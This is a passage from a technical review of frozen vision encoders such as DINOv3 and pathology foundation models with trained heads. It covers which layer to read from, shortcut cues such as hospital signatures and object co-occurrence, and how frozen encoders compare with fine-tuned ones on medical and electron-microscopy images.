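Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, had proposed a different cause, autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each image patch from the ones before it, as language models predict the next word. In four of the five vision encoders they probed (a supervised ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, which is autoregressive, accuracy peaked in the middle, as they had also seen in language models.

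Their only vision dataset was ImageNet-1k. Odonnat and colleagues object that the encoders' pretraining data included ImageNet, so this test could hardly reveal the effect of unfamiliar images. Results from the follow-up support the objection. On Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, reading from the best point gained 8.4 points for DINOv2 and 7.0 for DINOv3, neither of which is autoregressive, and 6.9 for AIMv2, which is. The effect therefore does not require autoregression. The pretraining objective still matters, though. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) reviews studies in which middle layers also classified best after a network had learned to color gray images.

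Depending on the task, a middle layer can also work better than the last one on ordinary images. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.9-billion-parameter encoder to match images with captions, then trained heads on its frozen layers for many tasks. Its middle layers came close to DINOv2 at detecting objects and estimating depth, but its last layer was much worse. DINOv2's features for reading text in images, in turn, were best in the middle of the network and much worse by the end. The closer a task was to what the encoder had learned in pretraining, the smaller the drop from the middle layers to the last.

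The detection test used COCO, a set of everyday photographs, so distance from the pretraining images probably doesn't explain the result there. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the last layers act as a decoder that turns general features into the single vector needed to match a caption. In a smaller model, this decoder seemed to take up about six layers. Improvements to the training recipe raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points over a standard CLIP, while the last layer's score soon stopped improving.

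Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, studied deployment shifts instead. They froze networks that others had trained on the task and attached linear heads to different layers. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they measured accuracy on the subgroup each classifier handled worst. With heads trained only on the original training images, the best middle layer of a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) reached 82.0%, compared with 56.0% for the last layer. Test images from minority groups lay further from the training images of the same group in the last layer than in earlier layers.

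Vision transformers benefited much less from using a middle layer. When the head was trained on plenty of labeled images from the new conditions, the best middle layer changed ViT accuracy by +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points on three datasets. The largest gains in Uselis and Oh are therefore weak evidence of how much DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 would benefit.

All four studies support using the last layer when the images resemble those the encoder was trained on and the task requires the same distinctions as that training. Unfamiliar images, an unfamiliar task or a change in the mix of subgroups can each break that condition, so the pretraining gap may not always be the main cause of the decline. For micrographs, an earlier layer may also help because DINOv3's unhelpful position signal grows from layer to layer.

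### Choosing without labels from the target

Trying every layer takes little computing, because one pass through the encoder produces the vectors at every point the head could read. But labeled images that resemble those in use are scarce.

If there is only a pretraining gap, the developer can compare layers on held-out images from the task, but a small held-out set is unreliable. With 200 images and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, about as large as the activation's advantage on speckle noise. Comparing heads on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but picking the best of 96 reading points favors those that scored well by chance. Comparing a few candidates and keeping a separate test set for the winner is safer.

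A deployment shift is harder to handle, since the layer that scores best on held-out images from the original source can be the wrong one. Uselis and Oh chose their layers using labeled images from the shifted conditions, even when they trained the heads only on original images. A developer without such labels may have only a result like the one on clean CIFAR-10, where the activation is almost 7 points worse, and would have no reason to choose it for a system that will later receive noisy images.

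Fixed rules avoid the search but don't work reliably. When the size of the shift is unknown, Odonnat and colleagues recommend the second normalization. In their results, it scored at most 1.1 points above and 0.4 points below the block output, so it is safe mainly because it makes so little difference. The follow-up proposes the activation in the last block, which improved results for 63.7% of the 270 combinations of encoder and dataset. But it lowered average accuracy for ViT-B, from 61.8% to 55.2%, and for three of the four sizes of DINOv3. For DINOv3, the ordinary output is still a sensible starting point.

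Another approach ranks the layers by a property of their features that can be measured without labels. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (2026) tried this with music encoders. Training probes on only the three top-ranked layers came within 0.4 points of the best layer on average. But the researchers picked the property for each family of tasks after seeing which one tracked accuracy best, so it is not yet clear that the method can choose well on a new task.

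### Heads that use several layers

A head can also receive several layers at once. The simplest way is to join their vectors end to end, but for ViT-B this turns 768 features into 9,216, and a probe trained on few labels can then easily fit irrelevant ones. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by selecting useful features from all layers before training the head. Across varied image tasks, it matched full fine-tuning on average and outperformed it on tasks far from the pretraining data. It also reduced training compute and storage at least a hundredfold. The comparison predates today's encoders, so the advantage over fine-tuning may not carry over to them.

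A smaller alternative is a weighted average of the layers, z = Σ aₗzₗ, where the weights aₗ are positive and add up to 1. This adds only 12 parameters for ViT-B, but it applies the same mixture to every image. An attention head over the layers can vary the mixture by image but has more parameters to train.

These heads remove the need to pick one layer by hand, but they still learn which layers to use from their training images. If the last layer predicts the labels best at the first hospital, training will favor it, even if an earlier layer would work better at the second. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses only familiar images to choose a combination of layers in a medical CLIP-type encoder. But the combination is meant to flag unfamiliar images, and one that reacts strongly to a change of scanner could be a poor choice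 for a classifier that should ignore that change.

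## How the head comes to rely on the wrong cues

A head can fail even when the frozen features contain everything the task needs. Besides the relevant object or tissue, the features also encode things like the background, the scanner and the color of the stain. If one of these cues tends to appear with a particular label in the head's training images, the head learns to rely on it. The head then makes mistakes on images where the cue appears with a different label. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

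The failure comes from a shift between training and deployment that is easy to miss, because each new image may closely resemble the training images. Only the pairing of cue and label has changed.

### A head with two features

Suppose a head separates tumor slides (y = +1) from healthy ones (y = −1), with both equally common. The encoder supplies two features. Feature a describes the tissue and equals y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Feature h identifies the hospital, with +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. In the training data, 90% of A's slides show tumors and 90% of B's are healthy. The hospital is related to a only through the diagnosis y.

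The best score for these data is the logarithm of the odds that a slide shows a tumor:

2a + h ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2a + 2.2h.

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression will come close to it, given enough slides. The head predicts a tumor when the score is positive. An average healthy slide from hospital A has a = −1 and h = +1, so its score is −2 + 2.2 = 0.2, and the head predicts a tumor.

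The table compares this head with one that does not use the hospital as a cue. Hospital and label "agree" when a tumor slide comes from hospital A or a healthy slide comes from hospital B.

| Slides on which hospital and label agree | Accuracy using a and h | Accuracy using a only |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| 50%, no relation | 72.1% | 84.1% |
| 10%, relation reversed | 51.3% | 84.1% |

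On held-out slides from the same two hospitals, the head with the shortcut scores almost 9 points higher, so a developer who relies on that test will choose the wrong head. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the same warning about Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with and without breast cancer metastases, where images from two of the hospitals differ clearly in color. More labels from the same source don't help, because 2.2 is the correct weight for that source. If hospital and label agree on every training slide, h alone fits the labels perfectly, and accuracy after a reversal can fall toward zero.

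### Objects without their usual company

In everyday photographs, the shortcut is often the rest of the scene. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested how much recognition suffers when an object appears without the things that usually surround it. For every pair of the 80 object classes in COCO, they computed how strongly the two go together:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

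where p(i) is the share of images that contain class i and p(i, j) the share that contain both. The value is 1 for classes that always appear together and 0 for unrelated ones. Two classes that each appear in 10% of images, and together in 5%, score ln 5 / −ln 0.05 = 0.54.

Photographs of very unusual combinations of objects and backgrounds are rare, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 images with Stable Diffusion. Each shows a main object with zero to five other objects, chosen to be either typical or atypical for it. When there are no other objects, only the background varies. Their main measure is the F1 score on typical scenes minus the F1 score on atypical scenes, averaged over scenes with zero to four other objects.

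In one experiment, linear probes were trained on ordinary COCO photographs to name every object class in an image. The probe on a frozen DINOv3 (ViT-B) scored 63.5 on typical scenes and 39.6 on atypical ones, a gap of 23.9 points. The gap was 10.8 points when the main object appeared alone and 37.2 when four other objects appeared with it. Poor image quality probably doesn't explain the gap, because people shown an earlier version of the images named the main object 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% of the time when it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO.

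The gap was 19.3 points for DINOv1, which learned from ImageNet, and 21.5 for DINOv2. It grew with each generation, even though the pretraining collections became much larger and more varied. The three encoders also differ in training method, so the change in data may not be the cause. Within the DINOv3 family, the gap was smaller for larger networks, falling from 28.1 points for ViT-S to 19.8 for ViT-H+.

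The gap was smaller on real photographs. On COCO images sorted by the same measure, the DINOv3 probe scored 71.8 with typical companions and 63.2 with atypical ones, a difference of 8.6 points. These sets have only 465 and 389 images, and their atypical pairs are less extreme than those in the generated images.

### What a retrained head recovers

Gairola and colleagues then trained the head on altered photographs and left DINOv3 unchanged. They pasted cut-outs of other objects into each training image, favoring classes that rarely appear with its largest object. The gap on generated scenes fell from 23.9 points to 6.0, mostly because the score on atypical scenes rose from 39.6 to 68.1. The frozen features therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but the head had learned to use it badly from ordinary photographs.

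Most of the gain came from pasting itself, since choosing the pasted classes at random still reduced the gap to 8.1 points. Both of these versions used some cut-outs from an image generator closely related to the one that made the test scenes, which may have helped, but pasting only real cut-outs also reduced the gap, to 9.2 points.

On real photographs, the benefit was much smaller. The version that favored unusual companions narrowed the gap from 8.6 points to 5.9, but more of that came from a drop on typical images (71.8 to 70.1) than from a gain on atypical ones (63.2 to 64.2).

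Gairola and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.0 points may reflect links between objects that a linear head can't separate from the frozen features. Their fine-tuning results fit this explanation. With random pasting, the gap was 8.1 points for the frozen encoder and −0.7 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on ordinary images left a gap of 22.2 points, so unfreezing the encoder helped little unless the training images also changed.

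The encoder may still represent the object despite the remaining gap. The gap comes from one training run of a linear head, and a head that learns which patch tokens to weight might do better, as it did on the small targets in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' study. Features that reflect an object's surroundings aren't necessarily defective either. A toaster is more likely to be present when there is a microwave nearby, and this information helps the head in most photographs.

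### The signature of the medical center

In pathology, the wrong cue is often the hospital a slide came from. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, which leaves recognizable traces on their slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested whether these traces carry over into the features of ten encoders pretrained on pathology images. Logistic regressions fitted to the frozen features of 2,000 small image patches, covering five cancer types from five medical centers, predicted the center with 93% to 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

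In June 2026, BIFOLD, a machine learning institute in Berlin, and its partners published a larger study with PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 patches from 34 centers. The center could again be predicted from the features of each of the 20 pathology encoders they tested, with 88% to 98% accuracy.

A readable signature isn't necessarily a dominant one, so PathoROB also examines each patch's nearest neighbors in feature space. It counts neighbors with the same tissue class but a different center (SO), and neighbors with a different class but the same center (OS). The robustness index is

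RI = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS),

with both sums taken over all patches. An index near 1 means that tissue mostly determines which patches lie close together, and an index near 0 means that the center does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range for the 20 encoders as 0.463 to 0.877. An earlier index by de Jong and colleagues has the same name but is a ratio that can exceed 1, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

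*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recalculated the index for 20 pathology encoders and added DINOv2 for comparison. The table shows some of the results on Camelyon, PathoROB's tumor-detection set. The accuracies come from a vote among each patch's nearest neighbors.

| Frozen encoder | Tumor or normal | Medical center | Robustness index |
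|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.01 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 |

UNI and Hibou-L recognize tumors about as well as the encoders above them, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. DINOv2, which was trained on web photographs, has a higher index than either but is worse at recognizing tumors. Pretraining on pathology slides narrows the pretraining gap, but it can produce features that are very sensitive to how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

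The index leaves out many patches because they have no SO or OS neighbors within the range it examines. On Camelyon, it rests on only 10% to 46% of patches, depending on the pathology encoder. Grisi and colleagues therefore compare every patch's average distance to its five nearest SO patches with its average distance to its five nearest OS patches. By this measure, the share of patches for which the center outweighs the tissue ranges from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

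Differences in color explain only part of the signature. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trained classifiers to identify which of 13 institutions had supplied a breast cancer image. With features from the encoder Prov-GigaPath, accuracy was 73.7%, and it fell to 57.9% after they standardized the stain colors.

### From a signature to a wrong diagnosis

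The signature does little harm if it is unrelated to the label in the head's training data. Lin and colleagues varied this relation while classifying lung cancer patches by subtype from Prov-GigaPath features. Accuracy was 89.6% when the training and test patches came from the same institutions, and 86.5% when the test patches came from new ones. When each training institution supplied only one subtype, accuracy at new institutions fell to 80.8%.

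They then reversed the relation, so an institution that supplied only one subtype for training supplied only the other for testing. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, from 90.1% on an ordinary split of the same patches. On whole slides of two kinds of sarcoma, the accuracy of a head on UNI features fell from 94.0% to 22.4%. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so this head was mostly following the institution. A complete reversal is an artificial worst case, and the smaller losses at new institutions are a better guide to ordinary use.

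Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested intermediate cases. They trained slide-level heads on six frozen pathology encoders and varied how strongly center was associated with label. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the center determines the label). The two-feature example above has V = 0.8. They kept the number of training slides fixed and always tested on slides with V = 0. Accuracy generally fell as V rose, although heads on two encoders pretrained with text, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on one breast cancer task.

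The layout of an encoder's features helps predict which heads will lose more accuracy. When Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes with increasingly strong links between center and label, encoders that grouped patches more by tissue lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets when the test patches came from centers in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other centers.

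Individual errors also suggest that classifiers rely on which medical center an image came from. De Jong and colleagues examined patches that a nearest-neighbor classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type. If the center had no effect, about one in five of the neighbors that caused these errors would come from the same center as the patch. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. BIFOLD describes a head that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the head associated with healthy tissue.

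*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested pathology encoders on soft tissue tumors under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several were fairly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Such slides give the head examples in which the stain changes but the diagnosis does not.

### Whether retraining the last layer is enough

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that a network trained on biased data often still learns the features that matter, and only its last layer weights them badly. The developer can therefore retrain only that layer on a small dataset in which every combination of cue and label is equally common. With a frozen pretrained encoder, this means training a linear probe on balanced data.

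In the two-feature example, the remedy completely removes the hospital's influence. When hospital and label are unrelated in the training data, the weight on h is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and accuracy is 84.1% however the two are related in use. But this requires the encoder to supply the two cues separately. If it supplied only their sum, a + h, no head could remove the hospital's influence. The best head trained on balanced data would then be right on 97.7% of slides where hospital and label agree but only 50% of the others, an average of 73.9%.

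De Jong and colleagues doubt that real features separate so neatly. Centers treat different patients, so medically relevant properties can vary with the center, and removing all information about the center may also remove information about some of those properties.

Balanced data can also be scarce. Carretero and colleagues' breast cancer set has 91 and 74 slides of the common subtype from its two centers, but only 18 and 21 of the rarer one. Keeping equal numbers from all four groups of center and subtype would leave 4 × 18 = 72 of the 204 slides. A developer could instead keep every slide and give the rare groups more weight, but the head would still have only 18 examples of the smallest group. Balancing is impossible if a center has supplied only one class.

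Later tests suggest that retraining helps but is not always enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images. They found that it could raise accuracy for the group where it was lowest, but the retrained network was still susceptible to spurious cues. The pasting experiment is the closest test on a current general-purpose encoder, although it altered the images instead of balancing labeled groups. Results on generated scenes also improved greatly in that experiment, but only fine-tuning closed the remaining gap.

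Balancing the known hospitals also doesn't guarantee accuracy at a new one. In Lin and colleagues' test on kidney cancer slides, training institutions could supply more than one subtype, but accuracy with Prov-GigaPath features fell from 95.2% to 86.6% at institutions outside the training data.

Another option is to correct the features before they reach the head. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each center shifts and stretches the features and reverses the effect. Carretero and colleagues found that it lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 cases. One likely reason is that when each center supplies mostly one diagnosis, removing the differences between centers can also remove the differences between diagnoses. According to BIFOLD, the corrections tested with PathoROB substantially reduced errors caused by the center but didn't eliminate them.

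Changing the encoder can weaken the center's signature in its features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the robustness index of every pathology encoder tested by 0.05 to 0.37, to final scores close to 0.9. The separation of tissue classes changed comparatively little, so most of the center's influence on these features was not needed to recognize tissue.

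## How large the failures are, by type of image

The performance gap between a frozen encoder and a better system measures the effect of freezing only if the two systems are otherwise alike. The most direct test is to train the same kind of head on the same encoder twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with its weights free to change. Researchers can measure how much pretraining on the right kind of image helps by putting the same head on a general encoder and a specialized one, and keeping both frozen.

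Many published studies compare a frozen general encoder with a specialist network designed for the task and trained in full. The specialist may also work at a higher resolution or process a scan in three dimensions, so freezing is only one possible reason for its lead.

### One encoder, frozen and fine-tuned

Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, ran the direct test with DINOv2 (ViT-B) on four medical datasets. They also tried a much larger head on the frozen encoder, a second transformer that receives the patch tokens and is about as big as the encoder. The datasets use different metrics, but a perfect score is 1 on all of them.

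| Images and score | Frozen, linear head | Frozen, transformer head | Fine-tuned, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (kappa) | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Mammograms (AUC) | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions (recall) | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.812 |

Fine-tuning helped on every dataset, but the transformer head alone recovered 66% to 84% of the gain, so the frozen patch tokens contained much of the information the linear head lacked. The linear head may have done worse partly because it received only the CLS token. However, the transformer head has 86 million parameters, which is no longer small, and training it gives up much of the saving that makes freezing attractive.

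The skin images are color photographs taken through a magnifier, so they look more like web photographs than mammograms do. Freezing the encoder still lowered scores on them substantially. The scores aren't comparable across datasets, but this result suggests that a frozen encoder can do poorly even on a familiar kind of image if the task depends on distinctions that rarely matter in web photographs.

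Freezing can also change which encoder looks best, so a developer who tests encoders only in frozen form could miss a large advantage. With frozen encoders and linear heads, DINOv2 scored below its predecessor DINOv1 on three of the four datasets, but after fine-tuning it scored higher on all four. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) found a similar pattern in factory photographs of surface defects. It compares two copies of a small convolutional network, one pretrained on ImageNet labels and the other trained to imitate DINOv3. The two did about equally well when frozen, but after full fine-tuning the second led by 10.29 points of mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

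### Chest X-rays and CT

The main source for a wider range of medical images is *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2026), a benchmark in which Liu, Chen and colleagues froze three sizes of DINOv3 (S, B and L) and trained a head for each task.

Linear probes did well on chest X-rays. On NIH-14, a set of 112,120 images with 14 findings, a probe had an AUC of 0.787 on DINOv3-L and 0.777 on BiomedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on images and text from medical articles. On a pneumonia dataset, BiomedCLIP did slightly better, with 0.883 against 0.871. Pretraining on medical images brought little or no advantage in this test, although the two encoders also differ in training method.

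Liu and colleagues passed each slice of a CT scan through DINOv3, averaged the slice vectors and trained a linear probe to recognize 18 abnormalities. DINOv3-B reached an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.731 for CT-CLIP, an encoder pretrained on CT scans and their reports. However, CT-CLIP was trained on only about 50,000 samples, and its score is a published baseline, so its head may differ from the linear probe used with DINOv3.

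A frozen encoder that does as well as a specialized one may still fall short of the best performance possible on the task. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks of 86 to 89 million parameters on seven X-ray datasets with 816,183 images in total. They compared the best of these with the full DINOv3, which has about 75 times as many parameters and was kept frozen under a lightweight head. The table gives the AUC on five of the adult datasets at two image sizes, in pixels per side.

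| Dataset | Frozen, 224 | Best fine-tuned, 224 | Frozen, 512 | Best fine-tuned, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.828 | 0.902 | 0.868 | 0.905 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| CheXpert | 0.768 | 0.805 | 0.789 | 0.825 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.838 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.885 |

The frozen encoder trailed fine-tuning on every dataset, by 0.031 to 0.046 at 512 pixels. ChestX-ray14 is the same collection as NIH-14 with a slightly different list of findings, so even the 0.787 counted as a success is below what fine-tuning achieved on nearly the same task (0.823). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the networks differ in size and some are convolutional, but it does show that a very large frozen encoder is no substitute for fine-tuning a modest one.

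On VinDr-CXR, low image resolution explains part of the gap between the frozen encoder and the best fine-tuned result. Going from 224 to 512 pixels raised the frozen encoder's AUC by 0.040 and the best fine-tuned result by only 0.003, which halved the gap. On ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the gap hardly changed.

Among the fine-tuned networks, higher resolution helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, and hardly at all with large findings such as an enlarged heart. DINOv3 had no consistent lead over DINOv2 at 224 pixels but did better on most adult datasets at 512. Increasing the resolution to 1,024 pixels brought a significant gain in only 2 of 15 tests and made each pass through the training data about six times slower. On children's X-rays, neither the resolution nor the choice between DINOv3, DINOv2 and ImageNet pretraining made much difference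 up to 512 pixels.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same networks. LoRA gave a lower AUC in every case, by 0.013 to 0.051. For the DINOv3 ViT-B, the drop was 0.041 to 0.051, which left it slightly below the frozen 6.7-billion-parameter encoder on all three datasets tested. The study didn't include a frozen ViT-B, so it doesn't show how much LoRA improved on freezing that network.

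The study also includes networks fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR and tested at 512 pixels on two other American datasets. Their AUC was 0.009 to 0.027 lower there than on MIMIC-CXR's own test images. For X-rays, changing hospitals seems to have lowered AUC less than relying on a frozen encoder did, though the datasets may also differ in difficulty.

### Tissue slides

A slide is too large for an encoder to process in one pass, so Liu and colleagues cut each slide into 224-pixel patches, which they passed through a frozen encoder. A head then learned how much weight to give each patch and classified the weighted average as tumor or normal. They used the same kind of head with every encoder, which makes the comparison between encoders fair.

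| Frozen encoder | AUC, Camelyon16 | Accuracy, Camelyon16 | Accuracy, new centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI (pathology) | 0.965 | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CONCH (pathology) | 0.961 | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.842 | 71.3% | 72.3% |
| DINOv3-S | 0.840 | 84.7% | 76.1% |
| DINOv3-B | 0.805 | 80.0% | 71.0% |

DINOv3's AUC was no higher than that of a ResNet-50, a much older design trained on ImageNet. The test set has only 129 slides, so the small differences among the general encoders mean little, but the gap of about 0.12 to the pathology encoders is unlikely to be chance. This is the benchmark's clearest case of a loss caused by the choice of encoder. Fine-tuning might narrow the gap, but nobody fine-tuned DINOv3.

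The last column shows accuracy under a deployment shift, on 324 slides from medical centers that supplied no training slides. UNI lost 1.4 points there, while DINOv3-S lost 8.6. On Camelyon16, most of DINOv3-S's errors were missed tumors, with a recall of 68% and a precision of 90%. At the new centers, most were false positives, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 59%.

This would happen if the new centers' slides shifted the features in a direction that raised the tumor score. A different mix of slides could explain some of the fall in precision, but not such a large rise in recall. UNI's features group strongly by medical center, so its small drop in performance suggests that the center predicted the diagnosis poorly in this training set.

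### Endoscopy, organs and the trouble with specialist baselines

Most of the other results in the benchmark are harder to interpret because the competitors are specialist models trained end to end. In frames from a swallowed camera capsule, DINOv3-B identified 11 kinds of finding with 77.7% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the best specialist. But the published methods in that comparison scored either 56% to 67% or about 99%. This gap suggests that the methods were tested on different splits of the video frames. If neighboring frames of one video are in both the training and test sets, the test is far too easy.

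DINOv3 also did worse when the task required finer distinctions. In video of robotic surgery, DINOv3-L separated instruments from tissue with an IoU of 92.2%, compared with 90.2% for SAM 2, a general segmentation model that was given a box around each instrument. When DINOv3-L also had to name the type of instrument, its score fell to 64.0%, while a specialist model reached 76.2%.

Liu and colleagues tested DINOv3-B on segmenting organs and tumors in CT and MRI scans, using the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. DINOv3-B's ten scores average 73.7%, although the paper reports 71.3%, and nnU-Net's average is 81.4%. DINOv3 came within about 3 points of nnU-Net on lung tumors and liver vessels but trailed by 12 on brain tumors. Some of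 the gap probably isn't due to DINOv3's training on photographs, because it processed the scans slice by slice and so lacked the three-dimensional context that nnU-Net can use.

Another test avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues aligned heart MRI scans from two moments of the heartbeat, keeping the alignment method fixed. Adding frozen DINOv3-B features to a conventional image descriptor raised the Dice score only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.759.

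### Tumors in PET scans

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. The usual tracer resembles sugar, which many tumors consume in large amounts. On whole-body scans with both PET and CT images as input, the best frozen DINOv3 reached a Dice score of 14.5%, compared with 62.5% for the best specialist. On scans of head and neck tumors, the scores were 40.1% and 55.9%.

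Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned structure and shape from photographs, and that PET scans, which map metabolism, are too different for such features to be useful. One of their own results complicates this hypothesis. DINOv3's features follow the anatomy well in CT, yet with CT alone the Dice score was 0.00 for all three model sizes on both datasets, while PET alone scored 7% to 11% on whole-body scans.

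In two of the CT runs, the head marked no tumors. Tumors fill a tiny share of a scan, so training can produce a head that labels everything healthy, and many tumors are hard to see on CT. A specialist model trained on CT alone would show whether the task was feasible, but every specialist in the comparison received both inputs.

With both inputs, DINOv3-B found 49% of the tumor volume on whole-body scans, but only 9.5% of the volume it marked was tumor. The tracer also collects in healthy organs such as the brain and bladder. The features may have captured the bright regions without helping the head distinguish tumors from organs that are normally bright. The problem could just as easily lie in the head or the slice-by-slice processing as in the encoder.

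Larger models did not reliably do better. DINOv3-B did worse than DINOv3-S on tissue slides, DINOv3-L did worse than DINOv3-B on CT, and the smallest model scored best on head and neck PET. Electron microscopy was an exception.

### Two verdicts on electron microscopy

Liu and colleagues describe DINOv3's failure on electron micrographs of brain tissue as catastrophic. The task was to separate every neuron from its neighbors. They scored the results by variation of information,

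VOI = H(S | T) + H(T | S),

where T is the true division of the image into neurons, S is the predicted one, and H(S | T) is the uncertainty about a pixel's predicted neuron when its true neuron is known. This term grows when the system splits a neuron into pieces, and H(T | S) grows when it merges several neurons into one. A perfect result scores 0.

| Dataset | Frozen DINOv3-S | Frozen DINOv3-L | Best specialist |
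|---|---|---|---|
| CREMI-A (fruit fly) | 3.94 | 1.78 | 0.57 |
| CREMI-B (fruit fly) | 6.71 | 3.27 | 0.68 |
| CREMI-C (fruit fly) | 9.15 | 4.39 | 1.06 |
| AC3/4 (mouse) | 8.97 | 2.77 | 0.88 |

The paper calls these errors an order of magnitude worse than the specialists'. That is about right for DINOv3-S, but DINOv3-L's errors are three to five times the specialists'. Since the larger model's errors are less than half the smaller model's, the DINOv3-S result is weak evidence of the limits of frozen encoders in general.

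A study of mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, comes to a much kinder verdict. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026), in *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, trained a convolutional head of about 4 million parameters on three frozen encoders. They then trained the same head together with LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W with

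W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Training changes only the two thin matrices B and A, which add about 2.4 million trainable parameters. Their product has rank at most r, here 16, and α = 32 scales the update. The table gives the IoU for mitochondria on a mouse dataset (Lucchi++) and a fruit fly dataset (VNC).

| Encoder (ViT-L) | Mouse, frozen | Mouse, LoRA | Fruit fly, frozen | Fruit fly, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
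| DINOv3 | 0.717 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| DINOv2 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.723 | 0.818 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.573 | 0.679 |

The gains of 4 to 12 points come from LoRA, because the head and training recipe stayed the same. The fruit fly figures are less certain because the test set has only three images. Networks trained end to end still did better on the mouse images, so even here the frozen encoder was usable but not excellent.

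The difference in task explains much of the disagreement. A mitochondrion is typically hundreds of nanometers across. In the mouse images, a patch covers 70 to 80 nanometers, so a mitochondrion spans several patches, and an error at its edge mislabels only a few pixels. The membrane between two neurons is about 10 nanometers thick, or two to three pixels in the CREMI images. The head has to trace this membrane without gaps, using features that each describe a patch 16 pixels wide.

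The scores magnify this difference. If two neurons cover 10,000 pixels each and the head misses 16 pixels of the membrane between them, the IoU for "neuron" is still 20,000/20,016, or 99.9%. But the gap joins the two neurons into one object, so VOI, with logarithms to base 2, rises from 0 to about 1, which is as bad as the specialists' result on CREMI-C.

The heads and training methods also differ. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann trained theirs to label each pixel as mitochondrion or background. Liu and colleagues used a light three-dimensional decoder and then assembled whole neurons with a separate program, a step in which small errors can spread.

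The two studies are therefore compatible. Frozen DINOv3 can find compact objects in electron micrographs, but it did badly at tracing every boundary. We don't know whether freezing caused that failure, because nobody repeated the neuron test with an adapted encoder. Průšek and colleagues combined a magnified view with full-resolution filters on neuronal membranes, and their result suggests that better input could recover some of the lost performance.

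Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann also trained one head on both datasets together. An early version of their paper reported that this greatly reduced accuracy. After they fixed an error in their code, the drop disappeared, and frozen DINOv3 averaged 0.793 across the two datasets with the shared head, compared with 0.775 with separate heads.

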